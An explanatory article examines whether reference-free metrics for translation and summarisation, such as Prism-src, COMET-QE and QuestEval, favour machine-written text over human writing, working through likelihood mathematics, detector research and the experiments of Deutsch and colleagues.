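# Why reference-free text generation metrics may favour machine-written output over human-written output

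## What are reference-free metrics, and how do we know whether one works?

Developers of software that writes text, such as translation systems and summarisers, need to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Having people rate the outputs is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic metrics, programs that give a text a numerical score for quality. Most of these are *reference-based metrics*, which measure how close the output is to a *reference*, a translation or summary of the same input written by a person. A *reference-free metric* computes its score from the input and the output alone. In translation, this is also called *quality estimation*.

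Reference-free metrics have no reference to compare a text against, so they use a model to score it, and this has led to a dispute. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argued that these metrics tend to favour machine-written text over human-written text because the scoring model is in effect a text generator itself. If so, researchers who rely on the metrics could mistake a drift towards machine-like prose for progress. To judge that claim, we need to know how the metrics produce scores and how to tell whether those scores are any good.

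### One sentence, two kinds of metric

Deutsch and colleagues give the German example "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater." A human translated it as "But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover," and a machine as "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat." *Kater* can mean either a cat or a hangover, and the machine translation uses the wrong meaning.

A reference-based metric takes both English sentences as input. The simplest metrics of this type count shared words. Seven of the eleven words in the machine's sentence also occur in the human one, but only three of its ten pairs of neighbouring words do. BLEU, the best-known metric of this type, combines counts of single words with counts of longer runs. The machine's sentence rightly loses points for "cat", but it loses at least as many for "sick", which is a good translation of *krank* but not the word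 the human translator chose.

A reference-free metric gets the German sentence and the machine's translation. That input doesn't show that "hangover" was the right answer, so the metric's *underlying model* has to supply the knowledge of German. In this case it fell short. Prism-src, one of the metrics that Deutsch and colleagues studied, gave the human translation −1.6 and the "cat" translation −0.4, where higher is better. The example is biased toward this result, since Deutsch and colleagues found the "cat" translation by searching for one that Prism-src would score highly.

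### Four ways to produce a score

*Likelihood-based metrics* use a probability. A translation model writes a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers can also run the model over a text that somebody else wrote and record how probable each token was. Multiplying all those probabilities would give a tiny number, so they add up logarithms instead. The logarithm of a probability is zero for a certainty and drops further below zero as the probability shrinks. Long texts would still come out worse than short ones, because every extra token pulls the sum down. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this and gives the average log-probability per token. For an input x and an output y of |y| tokens:

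score(y | x) = (1 / |y|) × Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens of y, x)

*Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (Thompson and Post, 2020) introduced Prism-src and a related metric that uses the human reference as x. One of its examples is a two-token text with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, whose natural logarithms, −1.20 and −0.51, average −0.86. In a longer example, x is "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid". An exact copy averages −0.13. Changing "Madrid" to "Berlin" produces one token with a log-probability of −10.34, roughly one chance in 31,000, and lowers the average to −1.06. The harmless rewording "Jason attended the University of Madrid" averages −0.57. The score measures how expected the wording is, and expected wording is often but not always good wording.

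Prism-src uses the foreign-language source as x. Its score of −0.4 for the "cat" sentence corresponds to a typical token probability of about two in three, and its −1.6 for the human version to about one in five. Thompson and Post trained the model on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages, without human quality ratings. BARTScore does the same kind of calculation with BART, a model that turns one text into another, and can score a summary given its document.

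*Question-answering metrics* mainly evaluate summaries. QuestEval generates questions and answers from both the document and the summary, then tries to answer each question using the other text. If a question from the document is "How many people were hurt?" and the summary gives a different number, the score drops. An optional component gives more weight to questions that a human-written summary would probably answer. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) points out that methods which check an output against its input can catch invented or missing content but are hard to apply to problems such as repetition and poor fluency.

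*Trained metrics* are models fitted to predict the ratings that people have given to translations. COMET-QE uses a multilingual encoder, a model that represents text as lists of numbers, to encode the source and the translation, and computes a predicted rating from the result. CometKiwi, which came out in 2022, also works from the source and the translation. Its scores run from 0 to 1, while Google's MetricX predicts an error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. Building a trained metric takes a great many human ratings. Translation has them largely because of the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose shared tasks test translation systems and metrics against human judgement.

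*Language-model judges* can work without special training. A researcher gives a general-purpose language model the source, the output and some instructions, and the model returns a grade. GEMBA does this for translation, and G-Eval for summaries and dialogue. Newer judges imitate more of a human annotator's routine. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report from Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes a judge called TransRubric that lists each error with its type and severity and gives a score from 0 to 100. The boundary between judges and trained metrics is loose, since the 2025 version of MetricX is a language model fine-tuned on human ratings.

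### Why do without a reference?

The simplest reason to do without references is that they are expensive, since people have to write and check each one. Ito and colleagues note that one reference is often not enough, because the same content can be worded well in many ways. For dialogue, it is hard even to decide what the reference should be, because a conversation can continue in many sensible ways.

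Human references become scarcer as evaluation spreads to more languages. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten language pairs in WMT's 2026 general translation task had no human reference of any kind. For that year's metrics task, WMT (2026) promised only references that people had made by correcting machine output, or *pseudo-references*, which are machine-written texts used in place of human ones.

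No reference is available in live use. When a shop's website translates a customer's review, nobody has already translated that review, but the shop may still want to know whether the translation is good enough to show. The WMT (2026) task overview includes a new task of this type, in which software must identify passages that are free of errors and can go to readers without a human check. Developers also use reference-free scores to choose among candidate outputs and to train new systems.

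### How researchers test a metric

A metric works if its scores agree with the judgement of people who can tell good text from bad, so testing one starts with human ratings. WMT gets them through *expert error annotation*, in which professionals mark the errors in a translation and rate how serious each one is, commonly under one of two protocols. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), annotators give each error a category, such as fluency or punctuation, and a severity. The score is the sum of the penalties, generally −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one, so a translation with "powerful cat" marked as a major error and "only one" as a minor one would score −6. Under ESA (Error Span Annotation), annotators mark errors and their severity without the categories, then set a slider between 0 and 100. The guidelines describe 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as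 "perfect". Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) used ESA for fourteen language pairs and MQM for two in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. In 2026 WMT moved to a contrastive form of ESA, which shows the annotator three systems' translations at once.

Raters disagree, sometimes by a lot. For *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged almost 16 points. Averages over many passages are much steadier, so they are a better standard for testing a metric than one person's score for one sentence.

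Researchers then measure how well the metric agrees with the ratings. One measure is correlation, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect step and about 0 when they are unrelated. Another is pairwise agreement, the percentage of translation pairs in which the translation the raters preferred also gets the higher metric score. Choosing at random would give about 50 percent.

They do this at two levels. At the *system level*, they average each translation system's scores over the whole test set and compare systems. At the *segment level*, they compare single passages. WMT compares translations only with other translations of the same passage, so a metric's result doesn't improve just because its scores reflect how hard each passage is.

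How well a metric appears to work depends heavily on whether it is tested on whole systems or single passages. In the 2025 results from Lavie and colleagues, for language pairs with references, GPT-4.1 judging without the reference agreed with the raters on which system was better in 85 percent of system pairs. CometKiwi agreed in 51.5 percent, barely better than chance. On single passages, the two scored almost the same, 0.489 and 0.484, on a stricter measure that also takes ties into account. Random mistakes on individual passages cancel out in an average, but a consistent lean towards one system does not. WMT's main system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, refines the agreement rate by also considering how strongly the data support one system being better. *Hy-MT3* reproduces some of WMT's 2026 results, in which Gemini 3.6 Flash, again without a reference, scored 0.924 on this measure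 and the 2022 CometKiwi scored 0.724.

A single agreement figure can also hide where a metric performs poorly. Kanojia and colleagues scored some 80,000 machine translations with three reference-free metrics and found that the metrics agreed closely with one another, mainly because all three could separate usable translations from broken ones. But they were not equally good at ranking the better translations. Among the translations that raters liked best in the 2025 data, MetricX's correlation with the ratings was 0.50 and CometKiwi's was 0.07.

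Human writing is another place where a weakness can go unnoticed. Take some invented numbers:

| Text | Human rating (0–100) | Metric score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | 0.60 |
| System B | 74 | 0.65 |
| System C | 78 | 0.70 |
| System D | 82 | 0.75 |
| System E | 86 | 0.80 |
| Human translation | 92 | 0.62 |

Without the last row, the metric's correlation with the ratings is 1, and it ranks all ten pairs of systems correctly. Adding the last row lowers the correlation to 0.34. The raters put the human translation above all five systems, but the metric puts it above only System A, so it gets four of the five new pairs wrong.

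Even when a test includes human text, the overall score can hide the problem. If a metric ranks twenty systems perfectly but puts last a human translation that the raters put first, it still gets 190 of 210 pairs right, or 90 percent. This example is closer to real conditions, since WMT's 2025 test had around twenty machine systems per language pair and scored human translations alongside them. Anyone who wants to know how a metric treats human writing has to look at the results for the human translations separately. The shift to corrected machine output and pseudo-references makes this harder, because it leaves fewer translations that a person wrote from scratch.

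### When is a score gap a bias?

A metric is *biased* between two groups of text if the gap between their scores is larger than the gap in quality that competent human raters find. Metrics and raters use different scales, so we have to convert between them to compare the gaps. For the machine translations in the table, four points of human rating correspond to 0.05 on the metric. The human translation was rated 92, so it should score about 0.88. It scored 0.62, about what a machine translation rated 72 would get, so the metric underrated it by about 20 rating points.

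Now suppose the raters had instead given the human translation 72. The metric would still place it below four of the five machine systems, and that ranking would be correct. A metric that prefers machine text is therefore not necessarily biased. This case is plausible, since Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that the human reference did not rank first in any of the three language pairs that WMT annotated with MQM in 2024.

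## Why would a metric reward text that resembles its own model's output?

Deutsch and colleagues gave a reason to expect a bias before looking at any scores. They argued that a reference-free metric is in effect a text generator, and that a generator used as a judge will overrate text like its own. The first claim holds for every reference-free metric, but the second needs an extra assumption. For likelihood-based metrics, elementary probability theory shows how that assumption leads to a gap between the scores of human and machine text, and when the gap disappears.

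### Every scorer is also a generator

Most systems that translate or summarise have two parts. A model gives a number to any pair of an input x and an output y, which Deutsch and colleagues write as θ(x, y). A search procedure then looks for the output with the highest number:

f(x) = argmax over y of θ(x, y)

"Argmax" means the y that makes the quantity largest. In a translation system, that quantity is usually the log-probability of the translation. The standard search procedure is beam search, which builds translations token by token and keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step.

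A reference-free metric also works from x and y alone, so it is a function M(x, y) of the same form as θ(x, y). Anyone can therefore put M in the place of θ and search for the output that M scores highest:

g(x) = argmax over y of M(x, y)

Every reference-free metric M defines a translation or summarisation system, g, that outputs the text M scores highest for each input, even if nobody has built it. No system can score higher than g on M. Running g exactly may take too much computing, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length.

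One of the three conclusions Deutsch and colleagues drew is that developers can maximise the metric when the system is handling new inputs, without a reference or further training. For Prism-src, they can run beam search with the metric's own translation model. COMET-QE has no efficient search of this kind, but they can generate candidates with another translation system and keep the one that COMET-QE scores highest, which is called reranking. For QuestEval, they can build a summary from the document's own sentences, adding whichever sentence raises the score most.

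Deutsch and colleagues also concluded that the metric favours systems that resemble g. This conclusion is less secure, because the definition of g doesn't guarantee that scores fall smoothly as outputs become less like g's. A metric could in principle give a very low score to a near-copy of its highest-scoring output. They supported the conclusion with experiments on translation and summarisation systems.

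Finally, Deutsch and colleagues conclude that the metric can mark down better text. An output better than g's must differ from it, so it can't score higher and will normally score lower. One of their examples is a German sentence about a football match, "Und mit Mann und Maus gegen Mainz verteidigt." The idiom *mit Mann und Maus* means "with all means available", and the human translator wrote "And threw everything they had into our defense." When they searched for the translation that Prism-src would score highest, they got "And defended with man and mouse against Mainz." Prism-src gave the human version −4.8, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 1 in 120. It gave the literal version −0.4, the same score as the "powerful cat".

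### The premise that the argument needs

A perfect metric Q(x, y) would always return the true quality of a text. It would need no reference either, so it too would define a generator. Developers could maximise Q at test time to produce the best possible translation. Q would rightly favour systems that resemble its own generator, and it would never mark down better text because no text could be better than that generator's output.

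The equivalence between metrics and generators therefore does not by itself show a bias. Evaluating without a reference is not a defect in itself either. *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Foster and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that human raters do best when they judge a translation from the source text alone.

The argument requires that the output a metric scores highest differ from the best output. No real metric is perfect, so this is true of all of them to some degree, and what matters is how far apart the two outputs are. Even a very imperfect metric need not favour machine text. For example, a metric that overrated long sentences would help long-winded people as much as long-winded software. For a metric to favour machine text, its errors must be in the same direction as those of the systems it scores.

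A translation model's most probable output can be very far from the best one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search procedure that was guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation, and used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8 percent of them, the most probable translation was empty. This happens because short texts have an advantage when scores aren't corrected for length. If each token of a 30-token translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 44,000. A model that gives stopping immediately a probability of 1 in 10,000 will then rank the empty translation above it. The system was usable because beam search usually misses the empty translation.

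Prism-src divides by length, which removes the advantage of an empty output. Stahlberg and Byrne also tried this correction. With it, exact search produced translations of about the right length, but on the half of the test set where they could run the comparison, these scored slightly lower on BLEU than those from ordinary beam search without it (36.4 against 37.0). They took this as a sign that dividing by length hides the fault without fixing it. A much better model of theirs still preferred the empty translation for 25.8 percent of sentences. Today's models are far stronger, but there is no reason to assume that their most probable output is their best.

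### Why not use the scoring model as the system?

The equivalence also raises what Agrawal and colleagues call a circularity concern. If a model can score translations reliably, why not use it to translate?

Part of the answer is practical, since the scoring model may be too large to run for every user or may have no efficient way to search for its highest-scoring output. Agrawal and colleagues found another answer more interesting: a model may rank other systems' translations correctly even though its own highest-scoring translations are worse than theirs.

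Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose four systems produce translations with a true quality of 90, 80, 65 and 40, and the metric ranks them correctly by scoring them 0.80, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.35. Suppose it would also give 0.95 to a fifth possible translation with a quality of only 50. A translation system that always output the text the metric scored highest would then be worse than three of the four systems. The ranking doesn't reveal this mistake unless one of the four produces the fifth translation or something like it. Agrawal and colleagues found that a real translation model can rank systems well in this way even when it isn't among the best translators.

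This is a good defence of reference-free metrics, but it fails if the systems under test drift towards the kind of text the metric scores highest, whether by coincidence, through similar training or because developers have tuned them on the metric. It also covers only the ranking of machine systems against one another, which is what Agrawal and colleagues tested, and not comparisons with human translations.

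### What a likelihood-based metric gives human text

For likelihood-based metrics, we can work out the average score of human text exactly. Different translators will render the same sentence differently, so let h(y) be the probability that a randomly chosen translator writes y. Let p(y) be the probability that the metric's underlying model gives to y. The average score of human text is then the log-probability of each version, weighted by how often people write it:

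average score = Σ h(y) log p(y)

We can split log p(y) into log h(y) minus log [h(y) / p(y)]. Putting this into the sum gives:

average score = −[H(h) + KL(h‖p)]

H(h) is the *entropy* of human writing, a measure of how much people vary. It is zero if everyone writes the same thing and grows as they spread out over more versions. KL(h‖p) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far human habits are from the model's. It is zero only if the two are identical, and is otherwise positive. (The formula is for whole texts. Dividing by length complicates the algebra, but the two ingredients stay the same.)

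The same formula applies to any writer, human or machine. A writer scores well by writing predictable text and by writing like the scoring model, neither of which is the same as quality.

In a hypothetical example, a German idiom has three possible English renderings, one literal and two idiomatic, and raters prefer either idiomatic version to the literal one. The scoring model gives the literal version a probability of 0.7 and the idiomatic versions 0.2 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. The table shows how different writers would score on average.

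| Writer | Literal | Idiomatic 1 | Idiomatic 2 | Entropy | Divergence from the model | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's top choice every time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random samples from the model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| A similar system | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.03 | −0.93 |
| Human translators | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 0.58 | −1.64 |

The human score, for example, is 0.2 × (−0.36) + 0.4 × (−1.61) + 0.4 × (−2.30), or −1.64. The last row's entropy and divergence seem to add up to 1.63 because of rounding. The metric ranks the four in the opposite order to how often they write a good rendering, which is 80 percent of the time for the humans, 40 percent for the similar system, 30 percent for the sampled model and never for the top-choice system.

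Disagreement with the model accounts for 0.58 of the human penalty, and variety accounts for the other 1.05. Variety lowers the average score of a group of translators who use both idiomatic renderings, even if the two are equally good.

Better training can't remove this part. If the model had learned human habits perfectly, p would also be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and human text would score −1.05, the same as the model's own random samples. But a system that always wrote one of the two most probable renderings would score −0.92, so the metric would rank it above human writers. Translation systems usually do favour probable renderings, because beam search looks for highly probable output.

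The gap can disappear or reverse. If the humans in the example had always chosen the literal rendering, they would have scored −0.36, the same as the model's top choice. This is roughly what happens with dates, names and stock legal phrases, which have one normal translation. A machine that always wrote the second idiomatic rendering would score −2.30, well below the humans. Likelihood-based metrics therefore reward text that concentrates on wording their model rates as probable. Machine text often does this, but the metrics don't detect authorship itself.

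Something similar happens with real translations. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) discusses a German sentence saying that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage", meaning that people could have seen it coming. The paper's translation model, using beam search, produced 'The outbreak came "with announcement"' and gave the whole sentence a log-probability of −2.82. Two human translators correctly wrote "predictably" and "on cue", but the model gave their sentences log-probabilities of −18.1 and −18.74.

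Freitag and colleagues found the same gap across a whole test set, and they had professional translators mark the errors, so the gap can be compared with quality. From English into German, human translations had an average log-probability of −38.0, against −11.5 for beam search, but they were much better, with an average error penalty of 0.39 against 2.03. From German into English, the log-probabilities were −23.0 and −6.1, and the human translations had a slightly larger penalty, 0.45 against 0.35. The model's probabilities favoured the machine by a wide margin in both directions, but the translators' error marks favoured it only from German into English. They scored the machine output with the same model that had written it, so the gap was probably wider than it would be for an unrelated system.

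Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, apply the same formula to language models that generate text without a source to translate. A common score for these models is *perplexity*, which converts the average log-probability per token into a positive number that is lower for more predictable text. They point out that a generator can lower its perplexity just by producing less varied text. The perplexity of a sample fell as they replaced more of it with copies of a single text. They also used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, to score text from four sizes of GPT-2. Its own text had the lowest perplexity, 7.5, compared with 8.5 for text from the more powerful GPT-2 XL.

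### The likelihood trap

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) tested the claim that the most probable text isn't the best. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences from across the whole range of probability, all written by a GPT-2 model to continue short prompts. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, and they named this fall the *likelihood trap*. For continuations of 30 tokens, as in their main experiments, −58 is an average of about −1.9 per token, or a typical token probability of one in seven.

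The text in the trap is mostly repetitive. After a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons' start to the 2015 football season, a sensible continuation about one of the team's players had a log-probability of −74. Another continuation had a much higher log-probability, −14, but soon began repeating the prompt word for word. Random sampling almost never produces such text because it makes up less than 0.5 percent of the model's total probability, but a procedure that searches for the highest score will find it.

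Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause of the trap, but they suggested that the model's random samples are often poor because of how it was trained. A language model is trained to minimise the divergence KL(h‖p) between its training text (h) and the model (p). This penalises the model severely for giving a low probability to something people wrote, but much less for giving a high probability to something nobody would write. The model therefore learns to give good text a high probability much better than it learns to avoid giving one to bad text. A metric that infers quality from high probability needs bad text to have a low probability.

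In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) proposed that text reads as human when it carries about as much surprise as the average text in the language, so that it is neither baffling nor dull. To test this, they generated stories with one model and news summaries with another, using several search and sampling methods, and had five people rate each of more than 3,000 examples. The human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts had about the same log-probability as random samples from the model, while the worst-rated machine texts tended to be much more probable. Raters ranked the human text first in 47 percent of cases and tied for first in another 16 percent.

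On this account, a likelihood-based metric works well up to the peak and badly beyond it. A clumsy system makes mistakes to which the model assigns low probability, so the metric correctly marks them down. That helps explain why Prism-src agreed reasonably well with human ratings of translation systems. Once a system is good enough to avoid such mistakes, further gains in probability may come from blander wording.

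Freitag and colleagues saw this in translation. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from their model and kept the one most similar to all the others, measured with a trained metric called BLEURT. For English into German, the chosen translations had a much lower log-probability than beam search's (−18.7 against −11.5) but also a lower error penalty (1.57 against 2.03), so the model could produce better translations than the ones it gave the highest probability.

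Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 open models the beginning of a professional short story and compared the author's next sentence with each model's own. The human sentence's negative log-probability, which is higher for less likely text, was two to four times that of the model's sentence. The gap was similar for news articles and essays. This seems to conflict with Meister and colleagues, who found human text about as probable as the model's samples. The results probably differ because Meister and colleagues used models fine-tuned on the same kind of text as the human examples, which shrinks the divergence term, while Sui's models had no special training on literary fiction.

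Sui also found that training a model to follow instructions widened the gap, except in two model families. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.3. The widening fits the formula, since such training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs. Surprising sentences got slightly higher quality scores, but the correlation was only about 0.1, and the scores came from another model rather than from readers. The study is therefore good evidence that human writing is less predictable, but only weak evidence that this makes it better.

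### Detectors of machine text use the same gap

People use the likelihood gap between machine and human text to detect machine-written essays and fake news. One of the oldest methods computes the average log-probability per token and flags any text that scores too high. A likelihood-based metric computes the same average but uses it to measure quality, so text flagged by this method gets a high score.

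Results for detectors that use likelihood show how often a likelihood score would rank machine text above human text. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) had five language models continue the openings of human-written texts and scored each result with the model that wrote it. In random pairs of one machine text and one human text, the machine text had the higher average log-probability 83 percent of the time for news articles, 82 percent for Wikipedia paragraphs and 95 percent for stories. The experiment didn't include quality ratings, so it doesn't show whether this preference was a mistake.

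Two details in the results match the formula. When Mitchell and colleagues restricted the models to their more probable tokens, which makes their writing less varied, the figure for news rose from 83 to 92 percent. The figure was 77 percent for the largest of the five models and 86 percent for the smallest, as one would expect if larger models imitate human writing more closely and so have a smaller divergence from it.

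As a refinement, DetectGPT makes many small rewrites of a passage, using a separate model to replace a few words at a time, and checks whether they are more or less probable than the original. Rewriting nearly always lowers the probability of machine text, but it may lower or raise that of human text. With this method, the figure for news rose to 97 percent. The rewrites are supposed to keep the meaning, so a metric could take points off a machine translation for a harmless change of wording simply because the model would not have picked the new wording. Mitchell and colleagues remark that models which imitate people imperfectly "essentially watermark themselves implicitly", a watermark being a hidden pattern that identifies the source of a text.

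Later detectors make the comparison without rewriting the text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) works token by token, and *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) explains Fast-DetectGPT's statistic. The detector takes the text's log-probability, subtracts the value expected for the model's own text, and divides by the typical spread. Machine text tends to score higher than human text. The subtraction is useful because some topics are more predictable than others, and raw probability does not separate this effect from authorship.

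The gap is an average, though, and individual texts overlap a great deal. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) compared human and machine texts using GPT-2 as the scorer. Average perplexity was 40.0 for human writing (standard deviation 19.3) and 30.2 for machine writing (standard deviation 12.2). Binoculars, a detector that uses a ratio of perplexities, was right only 50.3 percent of the time on the same material.

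Some people also write predictably. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) discusses work by Liang and colleagues on essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays that all seven of their detectors misclassified as machine-written had significantly lower perplexity. These writers resemble the humans in the worked example who always choose the literal rendering. A likelihood-based metric would score their text higher than that of a more adventurous human writer.

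### Why other systems resemble the scoring model

The formula gives a system a high score if its writing is both predictable and close to the metric's underlying model. The second condition matters because models that learn from the same text ought to resemble one another, since training moves each of them towards the same target. If two translation models both closely match the patterns in one collection of translated text, they can't be very different from each other. Where that collection contains few examples of an idiom, both models may well translate it literally.

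Translation researchers use much of the same training data. Freitag and colleagues trained their model partly on Europarl, the translated proceedings of the European Parliament, and Prism-src was trained partly on it too. Deutsch and colleagues add that models with the same training data tend to make similar mistakes. A professional translating a test sentence has a different background and is under no pressure to choose the most common wording.

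Models can resemble one another even across developers and generations. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite personal stories written by people, then measured the perplexity of each version with the smallest GPT-2. The originals averaged 22.8, GPT-5.4's rewrites 17.7, Claude's 20.7 and Gemini's 21.8. All three models made the stories more predictable to GPT-2, a much older model, but by very different amounts. Some of the drop could come from ordinary tidying, since correcting typing errors also makes a text more predictable.

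A developer who wants a fairer metric could therefore choose a scoring model trained differently from the systems under test. This would reduce the advantage of systems similar to the scoring model, but not the advantage of systems that write predictable text.

### Metrics that don't use probabilities

The formula applies only to likelihood-based metrics such as Prism-src and BARTScore. COMET-QE predicts the rating a person would give a translation, not the translation's probability, so if it undervalues human text, the cause must lie in the ratings it learned from or in how it generalises from them. Deutsch and colleagues expected COMET-QE to be less affected than Prism-src because it was trained on some ratings of human translations.

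QuestEval is a less clear case. It doesn't score the probability of a summary, but the component that weights its questions by importance was trained on the human-written summaries in a large collection of news articles. The summarisation systems tested by Deutsch and colleagues were trained on the same collection. Deutsch and colleagues suspected that the component and the systems had learned the same signs of a good summary, and that people don't rely on those signs when they write summaries.

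Language-model judges are even further from the formula. A judge generates text and assigns probabilities to every text it reads, but its grade is a response to an instruction, and no equation ties that grade to those probabilities. A judge might still grade familiar wording more generously. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, as they are for trained metrics.

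## What happened when the argument was tested on translation and summarisation?

Deutsch and colleagues tested their argument on Prism-src and COMET-QE, which score translations, and on QuestEval, which scores summaries. They searched for the outputs that each metric would score highest and checked where the human references ranked. They also checked whether systems scored better when their outputs were more similar to those highest-scoring ones.

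The translations came from WMT's 2019 shared tasks, with 18 language pairs and 10 to 20 systems for each. The test texts were news stories (Barrault, Bojar and colleagues, 2019, *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)*). The summaries came from two collections, SummEval with 16 systems and REALSumm with 25. Both use articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and their reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights published with the articles. The SummEval systems came out between 2017 and 2019, so the results concern much weaker systems than today's.

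Deutsch and colleagues report Prism-src results for 16 language pairs but COMET-QE results for only four. The COMET-QE candidates came from Facebook's 2019 WMT entry, which was available only between English and German and between English and Russian.

### How to find the highest-scoring output

For Prism-src, Deutsch and colleagues ran beam search with the metric's own model. For COMET-QE, they reranked the Facebook system's most probable translations of each sentence. Reranking finds only the highest-scoring translation on the list, so COMET-QE might score a translation outside the list higher.

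For QuestEval, the researchers built each summary by adding one article sentence at a time, up to a set length. A three-sentence summary of a 30-sentence article takes 87 scorings this way, compared with 4,060 for checking every combination. They also tried reranking summaries from BART.

All these procedures beat every competing system on the metric in question, in every language pair and both summary collections, often by a wide margin. For German to English, the best WMT entry scored 0.347 on COMET-QE and the reranked translations scored 0.478, 38 percent higher. These results confirm that developers can maximise at least these three metrics while a system is handling new inputs.

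It doesn't prove that the high-scoring outputs are bad, but the "powerful cat" and "man and mouse" translations, which came from the Prism-src search, show that they can be. Comparing the second one with the human version is a little unfair to the metric, because the human translator left out "against Mainz", and a metric that checks a translation against its source should penalise that. The machine version still gets the idiom wrong. We can't tell from two sentences chosen as illustrations how often this happens.

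### Were the highest-scoring outputs any good?

Deutsch and colleagues judged quality across whole test sets with reference-based metrics, mainly BLEURT for translations and ROUGE-2 for summaries. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a summary shares with the reference. The optimised outputs often scored average or worse. The Prism-src translations were about average on BLEURT, and the QuestEval summaries were among the worst in REALSumm on ROUGE-2.

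No human rated any of these outputs. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a fair comparison would have required paying people to re-rate the other systems' outputs as well. The reference-based metric used instead favours wording close to the human reference, so its scores are weak evidence that a reference-free metric marks down human wording.

The problem is worst for summaries. In *SummEval* (2020), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues had three people with experience in summarisation research rate summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. ROUGE-2 had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the relevance ratings, so it put about 65 percent of system pairs in the same order as the experts. Its correlation with the coherence ratings was 0.16. The set-up was favourable, with eleven references per article.

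ROUGE-2 also seems to undervalue copied sentences. LEAD-3, one of the systems in SummEval, just copies the first three sentences of the article. On the average of the four expert ratings, it comes second of 17 (counting two versions of one system), narrowly behind BART. On ROUGE-2, it comes 13th of the 15 systems that have both kinds of score. The summaries that maximise QuestEval also consist of copied sentences, so their low ROUGE-2 scores are weak evidence that they are poor summaries.

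For translation, other researchers supplied the missing human ratings. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues drew 200 candidate translations of each sentence, partly using a version of the same Facebook model, and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. Human raters scored the chosen translations from 1 ("no overlap in meaning") to 5 ("perfect translation"), and these were of "markedly lower quality" than translations from ordinary beam search.

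The automatic metrics gave conflicting results for those translations. On English to German with the Facebook model, reranking raised the score on COMET, a reference-based metric closely related to COMET-QE, from 0.580 to 0.601, while BLEU fell from 36.0 to 29.8. COMET rose on all four test sets, even though the translations were worse. So a reference-based metric can share the faults of a reference-free one, especially when the two have a similar design.

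Freitag and colleagues got a similar result for English-to-German translation, which three professional translators rated from 0 to 6. Translations from ordinary beam search averaged 4.47, compared with 4.05 after reranking with the 2020 version of COMET-QE and 3.44 with the 2021 version. The reranking chose from 1,000 random samples per sentence, some with little or no relation to the source, so it was more likely to select a very bad translation than if it had used beam-search candidates. The size of the drop therefore doesn't carry over to the reranking in the 2022 experiments, but the direction probably does.

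The same ratings also show that a low score from a reference-based metric doesn't by itself mean a translation is worse. Translations that Freitag and colleagues chose with BLEURT scored 25.4 on BLEU, against 34.3 for beam search, yet the professionals rated them higher (4.67 against 4.47).

Human ratings support the suspicion that maximising the COMET-QE score lowers quality. For Prism-src, the evidence is the BLEURT scores and the two mistranslated idioms. The experiments don't settle the question for QuestEval.

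### Where did the human references rank?

On Prism-src, many systems outscored the human reference in every language pair, and in German to English only one system scored lower. On QuestEval, nearly all the systems in both summary collections scored above the human reference. On COMET-QE, the references ranked higher relative to the WMT entries, but still scored far below translations reranked with COMET-QE.

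The test by Freitag and colleagues shows the same pattern for COMET-QE. The metric's 2020 version gave a human translation 39.7 and ordinary beam search 36.0, consistent with professionals' finding of far fewer errors in the human translation. But it gave the reranked translations 60.6. In this test, COMET-QE did not favour machine text in general, but it overrated machine text that had been selected using its scores.

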